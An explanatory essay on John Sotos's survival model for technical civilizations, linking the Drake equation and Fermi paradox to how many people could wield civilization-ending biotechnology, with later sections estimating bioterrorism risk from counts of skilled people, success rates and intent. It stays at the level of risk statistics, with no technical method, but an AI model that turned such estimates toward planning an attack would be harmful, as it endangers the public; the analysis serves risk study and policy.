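# Sotos's model of biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations

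## The question Sotos asked and the model he built

Astronomers define a technical civilization as a society that can send signals across interstellar space. Nobody knows how long such societies last, because humanity is the only known example and has had radio for little more than a century. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John G. Sotos (2019) proposed a small mathematical model of their survival. Until now, only a few people have had the power to end Earth's technical civilization. Biotechnology and other dual-use technologies, which can be used as readily for harm as for good, may give similar power to thousands or millions. Sotos asked how that shift would affect a civilization's life expectancy, on Earth or elsewhere. He used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people could have this power, and calculated a median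 survival of decades to centuries for humanity.

### The Drake equation and the silent sky

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He listed what one would have to know to estimate N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way with which communication might be possible, and multiplied the items together:

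N = R · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each such system. Life appears on a fraction fl of those planets, intelligence on a fraction fi of those with life, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species become detectable. L is the average number of years they stay detectable.

The first six factors multiply to give a birth rate, B, the number of communicating civilizations that appear in the galaxy each year. So N = B × L, just as a hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for five days has about fifty occupied beds. Drake and his colleagues guessed that B was about one a year, which made N roughly equal to L. Their guesses for L ranged from 1,000 to 100 million years.

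L matters for Sotos's purposes because it is the factor that depends on what a civilization does once it can communicate. Astronomers can count stars and planets, but no one has watched a technical civilization end. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give a range for L from 50 years to as many as ten billion, about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They put the uncertainty in fl at 200 orders of magnitude or more, because nobody knows how often chemistry turns into biology. Writers on the equation often call L its least certain factor, but that ranking makes sense only to someone who already believes that life starts easily.

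Many versions of this calculation give a large number of civilizations, yet we have seen no sign of any. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. His question is hard to dismiss because even slow ships could cross the galaxy in a few million years, a small fraction of its age.

The economist Robin Hanson later introduced the name Great Filter for whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. The hardest step may be behind humanity, perhaps at the origin of life, or still ahead, between radio and star travel. Hanson inferred that the easier life's path to the present stage was, the worse the outlook from here. Sotos's model describes a possible late filter that would be severe, since he calculates that one civilization in 10²⁴ would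 outlast 80 median lifetimes.

### Cooper's forerunner

The idea that engineered disease might be the filter predates Sotos's paper. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper argued that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age almost immediately uses its rocket-building computers to work out how its own genetic chemistry functions, and that some individual then uses this knowledge to design an "omnicidal pathogen", one that kills everybody.

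Cooper quantified the second step with a model in which a population of 10 billion grows by 2% a year, and each person has a yearly chance of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. The mean time to extinction in his model was 8,000 years.

The 8,000-year figure sounds milder than the inputs warrant. If each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance of making a release each year, there would be about a thousand releases in the first year, and ten halvings are enough to cut the population to ten million. The crash slows only because fewer people remain to attack one another. Taken at face value, the inputs imply that growth and killing balance at roughly 300,000 survivors, so the population would stay near that size for most of the 8,000 years, until a run of bad luck wiped it out. So few people could hardly keep up interstellar radio.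 Because L in the Drake equation depends on when a civilization stops transmitting, extinction is the wrong endpoint for estimating it. Sotos instead counts a civilization as ended when it becomes permanently unable to communicate across interstellar space, whether or not anyone is left alive.

### Why biotechnology, and why so early

To resolve the Fermi paradox this way, Sotos has to assume that every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it starts vigorously colonizing other star systems.

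Every technical civilization has an obvious motive to develop biotechnology. Any species that evolved falls ill and needs food, so understanding its own chemistry helps it with medicine and farming from early on. The means come with the rest of its technology. Cooper's point about rocket-building computers is that a species that can calculate a trajectory to another planet can also process a genome.

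On Earth, gene splicing arrived within about four years of the first Moon landing, and half a century later there is still no self-sufficient settlement anywhere else. This is evidence from a single planet, but a biology laboratory is so much cheaper than a starship that most technical civilizations would probably develop biotechnology before they settled other worlds.

The order matters because a pathogen that wipes out one planet could not easily reach a colony several light-years away. Ending a civilization of many independent worlds would require destroying each one separately, so a species that settled widely first would escape the argument. A civilization of machines might also escape, since it would have no cells for a pathogen to infect. But the mathematics below does not depend on biology, and any technology that could do as much damage and was in as many hands would have the same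 effect.

### From one holder to a lifetime

A civilization-ending technology is any means by which a single entity can end a civilization in Sotos's sense. The entity may be a person, a group, a state or a machine. E is the number of entities in the civilization that hold such a technology, and P is the probability per year that a given one of them triggers it, on purpose or by accident. Sotos treats E as a measure of how lethal the civilization's biotechnology has become and P as a measure of its "psychosociology", which covers everything about minds and institutions that affects the likelihood of use.

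One entity gets through one year without triggering its technology with probability 1 − P. If the entities act independently, their probabilities multiply, and all E of them get through the year with probability (1 − P)^E. Over y years the same factor applies y times:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

C(y) is the chance that the civilization still exists after y years. To find the median lifetime, set C(y) to one half and solve for y. Sotos's name for the result is LD50, for "lethal duration 50", by analogy with the lethal dose in toxicology that kills half the animals in a test:

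LD50 = ln(½) / (E · ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is nearly −P when P is small, and ln 2 is about 0.7. The same steps give the time to any other level of risk. LD01, the time by which the civilization has a 1% chance of having ended, is about 0.01/(EP).

The mean lifetime comes from adding up C(y) over all future time, which gives −1/(E · ln(1 − P)). Since −ln(1 − P) is always slightly larger than P, the mean always falls slightly below 1/(EP):

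L < 1 / (EP)

The product EP is the hazard rate. When it is small, it is roughly the chance that the civilization ends in a given year. Asteroids and other dangers outside the model can only shorten L further. The bound is slightly too strict because it counts only the years after the entities acquire the means to end the civilization, while L also includes any earlier years of radio use. For humanity those earlier years come to about a century, which is a small correction if 1/(EP) is in the thousands and a large one if it is in the tens.

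With this bound in place of L, the Drake equation becomes an inequality:

N < B / (EP)

If the hazard rate is one in a thousand per year and one civilization is born each year, as Drake guessed, the galaxy holds fewer than 1,000 communicating civilizations at a time. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use a figure of about a million Earth-like habitable planets. On their most optimistic assumption, each planet produces one technological civilization in about five billion years, which gives one birth every 5,000 years across the galaxy. At the same hazard rate, the upper limit on the average number of communicating civilizations falls to 0.2, so the galaxy would contain none most of the time.

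### A worked example, and what growth does to it

Suppose that 10,000 entities hold a civilization-ending technology and that P is 10⁻⁷ for each. Any one of them alone would take ten million years on average to trigger it, but together they produce a hazard rate of 0.001 per year. LD01 is then about 10 years and LD50 about 700, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%. The civilization's lifetime is short because so many entities hold the technology, even though each is very unlikely to trigger it in any given year.

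So far E has stayed fixed, which is hard to believe of a technology that gets cheaper and easier to learn. Sotos therefore also considers an E that grows. If E rises by a fraction g each year, the hazard rate rises with it, and the median lifetime falls to approximately

ln(1 + g × LD50) / g

where LD50 is the value for constant E. With growth of 1% a year, an LD50 of 600 years becomes ln(7)/0.01, or about 195 years. The table applies the two formulas to three starting values of E, with P at 10⁻⁷ throughout.

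| Entities at the start | LD01, constant E | LD50, constant E | LD50, E growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 years | 69,000 years | 650 years |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 690 years | 210 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 weeks | 7 years | 7 years |

Growth in E shortens median lifetimes most for the civilizations that would last longest if E were constant. With constant E, a civilization with 100 entities has a median lifetime a hundred times that of a civilization with 10,000. With 1% growth, its median lifetime is only about three times as long. E cannot grow forever, since it cannot exceed the number of people and machines, but the result in the first row does not depend on endless growth. After 650 years at 1%, the original 100 entities have become fewer than 70,000.

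### What the equations take for granted

The derivation assumes that entities act independently, that they share one unchanging P, that E stays constant except in the version with growth, that the technology never fails, and that its first use ends the civilization permanently. Some of these assumptions matter much less than they seem to.

Assuming that every entity has the same P barely affects the result. If entities differ, the hazard rate is the sum of their separate probabilities, so a population with many harmless members and a few reckless ones behaves like a uniform population with the same average. The assumption that the means never fails also mostly affects how P is defined. If only one release in twenty would succeed, P should count only successful releases and is a twentieth as large. But a failed attack would frighten people into taking precautions, and the equations don't account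 for that change in behaviour.

Assuming independence makes the model too pessimistic if entities tend to act together. If wars or imitation cause triggers to cluster while each entity's yearly P stays the same, the same average number of triggers falls into fewer years. More years then pass without a trigger, and the civilization lasts longer, because only the first trigger counts.

The constant hazard rate deserves more suspicion, although Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, use the same exponential curve for the lifetimes of intelligences that leave detectable traces. They chose it mainly because it is the simplest available. They also note that the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record follow such a curve reasonably well out to 400 million years, and that those of past human civilizations fit one with a mean of 336 years. As they acknowledge, neither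 sample closely resembles a technical civilization that might destroy itself. An empire that falls usually leaves neighbours and heirs, and no fossil family had technology that could destroy it. They also give the main objection, that a species which has lasted a long time has presumably developed traits that help it last longer. In response, they cite Cooper's point that the capacity for self-destruction grows with technology.

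One can build the objection into a different model. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, examine what follows if the remaining life expectancy of a technosignature, meaning any detectable trace of technology, is roughly proportional to its age. Under Sotos's constant EP, by contrast, a civilization that has survived for 10,000 years has the same prospects as one that has just acquired the technology. But the average hazard can still fall with age when each civilization's EP is constant. If civilizations differ in EP, those with higher EP tend to die out earlier, so the average hazard among the survivors falls even though no single civilization has become safer.

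*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) covers civilizations that collapse and recover, and are therefore detectable for only part of their history. For such a civilization, a release would cause an interval of silence, and L would be the sum of several transmitting periods. Sotos's definition excludes these cases, since a means that allows recovery is not civilization-ending. The exclusion is legitimate, but it makes E harder to estimate, because an entity counts only if it can stop a civilization from ever recovering, which requires much more than the ability to kill a great many people.

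### Whether defence can bring E to zero

Sotos does not count on vaccines, air filters and early detection to stop every agent that anyone might design. If they could, nobody would hold a civilization-ending technology, E would be zero, and the model would no longer apply. There are good reasons to doubt that they could. Defences would have to cover everything that thousands of people might think of, because an attacker needs only one gap. A new agent would spread while laboratories were still identifying it, and a remedy would then have to reach most of the population. The technology is also dual-use, so training people to build defences increases the number who could mount an attack.

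An imperfect defence still extends a civilization's median lifetime, but by much less if E, the number of holders, is growing. Steady growth eventually offsets any one-off improvement. If E is constant and the LD50 is 600 years, a defence that stops 99% of otherwise successful releases raises the median a hundredfold, to 60,000 years. If E instead grows by 1% a year, the same defence raises the median from about 195 years to about 640.

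The formula also gives a more hopeful result if EP falls over time. Suppose EP starts at 0.001, as in the worked example, and defence, regulation or better institutions then reduce it by 1% a year. The yearly risks add up to about 0.1 over the whole of the future, so the civilization has a 90% chance of never ending in this way. Defence therefore has to keep the hazard rate falling for centuries, but it does not have to bring E to zero by any particular date.

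For a civilization in humanity's position, this makes limiting the spread of the capability at least as important as limiting the capability itself. Slowing the growth of E also makes every other defence last longer. Reducing P matters just as much in the formula, since halving each holder's yearly chance of use has the same effect as halving the number of holders. P includes accidents, which laboratories can reduce without knowing anyone's intentions. In the worked example, the chance that the civilization has ended reaches 1% after ten years. Because the model treats the first disaster as the end of the civilization, waiting for one before limiting E would be too late.

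## Whether the model explains the silence of the sky

The visible universe holds about 10²⁴ stars, and astronomers know of a technical civilization around only one of them. Sotos offers the survival formula as an explanation. Under the formula, half of all civilizations remain after one LD50, a quarter after two, and about one in 10²⁴ after 80. With a million entities and a P of 10⁻⁹, which he calls optimistic, the LD50 is about 700 years, so 80 of them take about 56,000 years, a very short time on the timescale of a galaxy.

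The figure of one in 10²⁴ describes a cohort of civilizations that all start at the same moment, but in reality new ones would keep starting. If each of the 10²⁴ stars produced one civilization at some point in ten billion years, 10¹⁴ would start every year, and at a hazard rate of 0.001 about 10¹⁷ would be transmitting at any time. The model therefore can't explain an absence of young civilizations, but it could explain why none grow old enough to settle other stars. That would still resolve much of the Fermi paradox, because a fully settled galaxy would be much harder to miss than distant radio signals.

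Whether it would stop practically all civilizations depends on how long settlement takes, how much civilizations differ, and whether any escape the danger altogether. The calculations on these three points apply simple arithmetic to Sotos's formula and are not published results.

### How much time the filter has

A civilization with independent settlements around other stars is largely out of danger, so the filter has to destroy civilizations before they reach that stage. Suppose founding the settlements takes 500 years from the time the technology spreads. At a hazard rate (EP) of 0.001 per year, 61% of civilizations survive that long. For only one in 10²⁴ to survive, EP has to be about 0.11, which means an LD50 of about 6 years.

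An EP of 0.11 is possible. With a million entities, it corresponds to a P of about 10⁻⁷, a value that Sotos uses elsewhere. But it is 110 times the hazard rate in his illustration of the filter, and it reduces a civilization's median remaining lifetime from 700 years to six.

Sotos's best reply is that E would grow. If EP starts at 0.001 and E rises by 1% a year, the chance of survival falls to one in 10²⁴ after about 630 years. By then E would be about 550 times its starting value, so a civilization that began with 10,000 entities would have 5.5 million, still less than a thousandth of Earth's present population. The claim then holds on fairly modest assumptions, provided that growth continues for six centuries and P does not fall to offset it.

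Sotos could also deny that the first settlement ends the danger. He treats each inhabited planet as a separate civilization with its own E and P, so settlers may face the same danger on their new planet. Suppose each settlement must survive for some time before it can launch ships, and then founds ten more. At a hazard rate of 0.001 per year, a wait of 1,000 years gives each settlement 3.7 successors on average, and the line spreads. If the wait is 3,000 years, the average falls to 0.5 and the line dies out after a few generations. The danger would then still act as a filter, even though some civilizations reached other stars.

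Waits could be long, since Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 3,000 years to travel between neighbouring Earth-like planets. But a new settlement has few people and therefore few entities, so its hazard rate should be low while it gets established.

### Differences between civilizations

Sotos says that if P varies around a mean, survival is even less likely than his formula implies. This is correct within one civilization, because the chance that every entity holds back is the product of the 1 − P terms, and for a given average P that product is largest when the terms are equal. His extreme case is an entity with a P of 1, such as someone who learns the technology specifically to end civilization. The effect is negligible for small values of P.

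Differences between civilizations have the opposite effect. Suppose two civilizations have hazard rates of 0.0002 and 0.0018 per year, which average 0.001. After 5,000 years, the safer one has a 37% chance of surviving and the other almost none, so the average is about 18%. If both had a hazard rate of 0.001, each would have a chance of only 0.7%. Because the survival curve bends upwards, the average chance of survival across different hazard rates is always higher than the chance at the average rate, an example of Jensen's inequality.

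The difference becomes enormous over 80 median lifetimes. If hazard rates follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, average survival after y years is 1/(1 + mean EP × y). After 80 LD50, with LD50 calculated from the mean hazard rate, average survival is about 2%. Smaller differences in hazard rates also matter, as the table shows for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential.

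| Standard deviation of hazard rates, relative to the mean | Share surviving at 80 LD50 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 50% | 1 in 49,000 |
| 100% (exponential) | 1 in 56 |

If all civilizations share one hazard rate and we are unsure what it is, the expected share of survivors is still 2%, but the true share could be close to 100% or close to zero. With the exponential distribution, there is a 37% chance that the shared rate exceeds the mean, in which case fewer than one civilization in 10²⁴ would survive.

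Sotos could reply that hazard rates have a minimum, because all evolved life is vulnerable to biological attack and perhaps no society of intelligent individuals is entirely free of malice and error. If every civilization had an EP of at least 10⁻⁴, no more than one in 10²⁴ would survive 550,000 years, however much their rates varied above that level. But the filter would then need half a million years to work. Sotos also accepts that nobody can estimate P for extraterrestrials from first principles, so there is little basis for assuming it has a minimum.

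### The exceptions

If one civilization in a million reduces EP to zero, the fraction that survives never falls below one in a million, however long the others are exposed. Of 10²⁴ civilizations, 10¹⁸ would last indefinitely.

Sandberg and colleagues object to every explanation that relies on self-destruction. Even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, they argue, the Fermi paradox would be almost as puzzling, because the remaining 1% could still make themselves visible. Most of the estimates they cite for settling the whole Galaxy are around ten million years, so a single early survivor would have had plenty of time to do so.

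Sotos thinks a lasting zero is hard to reach. He doubts that anything short of perfect surveillance of every entity could bring P to zero, and even that might only reduce the number of entities, since whoever runs the surveillance could keep the technology. Even a small number of entities is dangerous. He puts E for Earth at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and with E at 2, a median lifetime of 1,000 years requires a P below 0.00035.

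Defence could take just as long to bring E to zero. The influenza A virus alone has about 880 million possible variants with two altered genetic letters and 12 trillion with three, although only a small fraction would work. Sotos points out that if biology allowed a million distinct attacks and each took a year to counter, E would stay above zero for a million years.

These are good reasons to expect few exceptions, but the argument requires practically none. Steady improvement can be enough to give a civilization a good chance of lasting forever, even if its hazard rate never reaches zero, as in the earlier example of a rate falling by 1% a year. Sotos's best remaining reply is that whatever makes a civilization safe also keeps it at home. A government that watches every laboratory might refuse to let ships travel beyond its control. That would explain the silence, but only if every safe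 civilization made the same choice.

### What the observations require

Explaining the silence of the Galaxy may not require odds as extreme as one in 10²⁴. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020) estimates how many civilizations the Galaxy could hold if life and technology arose on every suitable planet. The Galaxy has formed about eight stars a year on average. A tenth of them have a suitable mass, and at most a fifth of those have a roughly Earth-sized planet in a roughly Earth-like orbit. This gives about 0.1 habitable planets a year, so N is at most 0.1 × L. With a hazard rate of 0.001, L is about 1,000 years, and the Galaxy would hold up to 100 communicating civilizations.

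A hundred civilizations would be hard to notice because they would be about 8,000 light-years apart, by Prantzos's formula. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that a civilization like ours could detect radio leakage like its own from about 60 light-years away, and a deliberate beam like the 1974 Arecibo message from at most about 4,800.

They would also be unlikely to have visited us. Prantzos treats each civilization as the centre of a sphere that expands for as long as the civilization lasts, and takes the chance of contact to be the share of the Galaxy that the spheres together cover. For 100 civilizations that last 1,000 years and expand at a tenth of the speed of light, the formula gives a chance of about six in a million. At speeds Prantzos considers realistic, below a hundredth of the speed of light, civilizations would have to last more than about a million years to cover the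 Galaxy.

This supports a weaker version of Sotos's claim, in which lifetimes of about a thousand years are short enough to explain the silence. But Prantzos assumes that all civilizations have similar lifetimes. The volume a civilization can reach grows with the square or cube of its lifetime, so a few long-lived ones could reach more space than all the others. If one in a million lasted ten million years, the maximum birth rate of 0.1 a year would produce one every ten million years, or about a thousand over the Galaxy's history. Each could cross the Galaxy at a hundredth of the speed of light.

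Rahvar and Rouhani reason in the other direction, using the silence to set a limit on L. In their most optimistic case, one civilization arises every 5,000 years, so L can be at most about 5,000 years if, on average, no more than one civilization exists at a time. The limit falls from 50,000 years to 500 as the number of habitable planets rises from 100,000 to ten million, the range they consider plausible.

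The lifetime implied by a hazard rate of 0.001 is well within the 5,000-year limit, but this only weakly supports Sotos's model because the limit assumes that civilizations arise easily. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produced a civilization, the limit would rise to five million years. Rahvar and Rouhani describe their result as a constraint, not a prediction, and add that lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 years would also be consistent with silence, since civilizations could coexist without detecting one another.

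### Whether life or intelligence is rare

The main alternative explanation is that almost no other technical civilizations arise in the first place. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes largely from multiplying single best guesses in the Drake equation as if they were certain.

They illustrate this with an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance of intelligent life around each star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star and an expected 100 civilizations, so an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but much of that average comes from a minority of crowded galaxies.

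Their own estimates of the real uncertainties give a mean for N of 27 million and a median of only 0.32. Before considering the silence, they put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52%. Accounting for the silence raises this to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on the type of evidence. Failed radio searches barely change the figure, while the absence of any sign of interstellar settlement changes it a great deal.

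Their calculation also shows which factors we should revise in light of the silence. The median estimate for the fraction of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, while the median for L falls by a factor of about two at most. This is because our uncertainty about the origin of life covers so many orders of magnitude that making life rarer easily explains the silence. Someone with independent grounds to expect short lifetimes can still expect them, but the silence adds little support for that view.

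The answer depends mainly on how uncertain we are about the steps that led to intelligent life on Earth. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if that uncertainty shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that had begun independently on Mars or another planet would reduce it substantially. Intelligence could still be the rare step, as some evolutionary biologists believe, but explanations like Sotos's would become considerably more plausible.

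### What our own survival can show

Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without ending its civilization. This is weaker evidence of a low hazard rate than it seems, because only a civilization that had survived could observe such a record.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we underestimate catastrophic risks because we can only observe histories in which people survived. In their example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of the histories in which people survive, only one in eleven includes the catastrophe. Anyone who estimated the risk from the historical record would therefore put it at about 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, they would put the risk at zero, however high it really was.

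Their paper deals mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. It applies only partly to Sotos's model, because people could survive the end of a civilization in his sense and know it had happened.

Other writers reject the reasoning itself. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that unobservable histories bias our estimates in this way. The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses an example with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. Someone picks one at random, plays Russian roulette with it and survives. The player should keep the same gun for a second round, because it is almost certainly the safer one. If survival were no evidence, there would be no reason to prefer either gun. Survivors see too few disasters, but they are also more likely to exist where disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel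 out.

That argument seems right for decisions about risk, but we can learn little from only eighty years of survival. A hazard rate of 0.11 would have left only about one civilization in 7,000 intact, so survival is strong evidence against a rate that high. A rate of 0.001 would have left 92% intact, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. The record also comes from a period when very few entities could end civilization, so it is weak evidence about a future in which thousands could.

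### Whether the filter lies ahead

Our existence might also be evidence of where the Great Filter is. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which holds that a possible world is more likely the more observers it contains who could be us. Suppose two worlds are equally plausible before we apply SIA. In one, a planet in a million reaches our stage and a thousandth of those go on to spread through space. In the other, a planet in a thousand reaches our stage and a millionth of those go on. Both look equally empty, but the second has a thousand times as many civilizations like ours. Under SIA it is therefore a thousand times more likely, so the filter is probably ahead of us.

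Grace's later summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, extends the conclusion to two rival principles of reasoning about observers. Under one of them, the conclusion depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. Robin Hanson accepted the argument in *Very Bad News*.

Stuart Armstrong at first agreed too, but in *SIA won't doom you* he objected that the result depends on which worlds we initially consider plausible. If worlds with early filters also tend to have more planets, they can contain just as many civilizations at our stage, and SIA no longer favours a late filter. Grace answered that the shift toward a late filter remains among worlds of any given size, and that one could avoid many ordinary inferences by adjusting the starting assumptions in the same way. Armstrong still expected SIA to slightly raise the probability of doom.

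SIA also weakens the case for rarity, because it counts heavily against the hypothesis that life almost never begins. Anyone who accepts SIA has more reason to take late filters seriously than Sandberg and colleagues' figures suggest. But SIA does not identify which late filter is responsible. Travel between stars might be too difficult, in which case civilizations could live for millions of years around their own suns without anyone else noticing.

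## How many people could cause a catastrophe, and how many would try

The lack of detected signals from other civilizations is consistent with a wide range of hazard rates, so estimating EP for humanity requires evidence from Earth. Researchers have counted people with relevant training, studied past plots and asked specialists about events that have never happened. Their work gives some support to a P of about 10⁻⁷ for releasing a pathogen, but that is a much smaller event than ending a civilization.

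### Counting people with the skills

For *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos searched PubMed for papers from 2008 to 2015 filed under the standard heading "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, news items and the like, 585,004 papers remained, with about 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

Sotos treats these authors as a pool from which E could grow, since people who already work with genes could presumably learn to use a civilization-ending genetic technique if someone discovered one. If E reached 180,000, a P of 10⁻⁷ would give a median survival of about 39 years and a P of 10⁻⁸ about 390 years, which matches his forecast of decades to centuries. He also imagines hospitals employing perhaps a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. Keeping the risk below 1% for ten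 years would then require a P under 10⁻⁹, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature".

Authorship is weak evidence of ability, because papers also list statisticians and physicians who may never have handled a virus, and the heading is broad enough to include genetic testing. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. His definition of E is also stricter than his count. It requires the "full stack", meaning that an entity can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a scale that silences the civilization. He puts E for Earth at about 2 even though nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known.

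Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares it to a trade learned through apprenticeship, and says that having a recipe for a soufflé does not mean one can bake it. Many of the authors Sotos counts have trained this way, but often in a different speciality.

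The count also misses capable people who don't publish, such as technicians and staff at private or military laboratories. Sotos calls 180,000 a maximum because some authors publish under several names, but different people also share names, which lowers the count. The figure is a reasonable guess at how many people already have some of the needed skills, but a poor guess at how many could cause a catastrophe now.

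### Whether some of them would want to

Sotos has no comparable data for P. He assumes values such as 10⁻⁷ and works out what follows.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to think P is above zero. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. He considers the hypothesis unproven, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

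Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even if it harmed them greatly. People differ so much in character and circumstances that for almost any action, however self-defeating, some small fraction will choose it, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. If enough people are able to destroy civilization, some of them will also be willing. Bostrom imagines a technology with which five semi-skilled people could kill billions after a year's work, and expects that civilization would probably last only a few years. In Sotos's model, a median lifetime of three years corresponds to an EP of about 0.23, or 2.3 million such teams if P is 10⁻⁷.

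This is a good argument that P is not zero, but it doesn't show how large P is. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. If the rate were one in a million, a group of 180,000 capable people would probably include nobody who wanted to destroy civilization.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual. He argues that its membership is not fixed and that totalitarianism radicalizes many of the people in it. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist who has suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade Earth. He therefore recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people. He also warns that the surveillance Bostrom considers could create more of the people it is meant to stop. The mechanism is believable,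 but a novel is not evidence of how large the effect is.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual (the number of people willing to attack) would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If every power of ten is about equally likely, halving the residual helps only when the number required falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of a range of three to six powers.

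In Sotos's model, one attacker is always enough to end a civilization, so halving P doubles the median lifetime. But that may not help much, because a civilization whose median lifetime rises from 7 years to 14 is still almost certain to end within a century.

### Why powerful actors may be the likelier culprits

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete to succeed. An actor's chance of completing a step rises along an S-shaped curve with its power, meaning its resources and skill. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

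A simplified example shows how the number of actors trades off against their power. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every powerful one, and all of them try. A weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step, and a powerful one has a 90% chance. If an attack takes six steps, the powerful actor succeeds about 53% of the time, while the 10,000 weak actors together produce an average of 0.01 successes. If it takes two steps, the powerful actor succeeds 81% of the time, and the weak actors produce an average of about 100 successes.

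Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a powerful actor is more likely to be behind a biological attack, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps needed for an attack falls. When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits who succeeds the most. E could therefore stay low through years of progress on the easier steps, then jump when someone removes the hardest one.

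### An estimate with six factors

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantified a chain of this kind for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. He considered only lone actors, meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. He defined an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

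Sotos's first factor is the number of people with enough education and money to try to cause a catastrophe. He calculated it by scaling American degree and wealth statistics up to the world. This is among the best-supported parts of the estimate.

Laboratory success, the share of those people who could make a known virus, is much less certain. When he wrote, Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well novices perform such work. A survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, implied success rates of about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. Success also depends on persistence. Righetti assumes that about half of those still trying give up each time the effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month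 would continue for a year.

The third factor, operational success, depends on overcoming practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons, of which 10 succeeded. Righetti adjusted for the likelihood that anyone who succeeded in the laboratory would be unusually capable.

Intent is the hardest factor to estimate. From case histories, Righetti judged that about two people with science degrees in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or about 0.01 per million graduates per year. Some abandoned and foiled plots do not appear in public records. For comparison, the rate of assassination attempts on American presidents is about 0.1 per million people per year. Righetti gave biologists a higher rate because they know more about the option and are more likely to succeed. His survey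 produced much higher rates, up to 100 per million, which he treated as an upper bound because some respondents seemed to have misread the question.

He put the fifth factor, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, at about 20%. He based this figure largely on private conversations with experts and withheld some of the reasoning as too sensitive to publish. The sixth factor is the number of deaths, which he estimated from the record of natural epidemics at 2.5 million for an average epidemic.

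The first four factors differ between groups:

| Righetti's central estimates | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

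Multiplying the first three rows gives about 98,000 capable people. Righetti's simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives 89,000, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000. The chance that one of them carries out an attack is about 1% a year, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, with an interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year.

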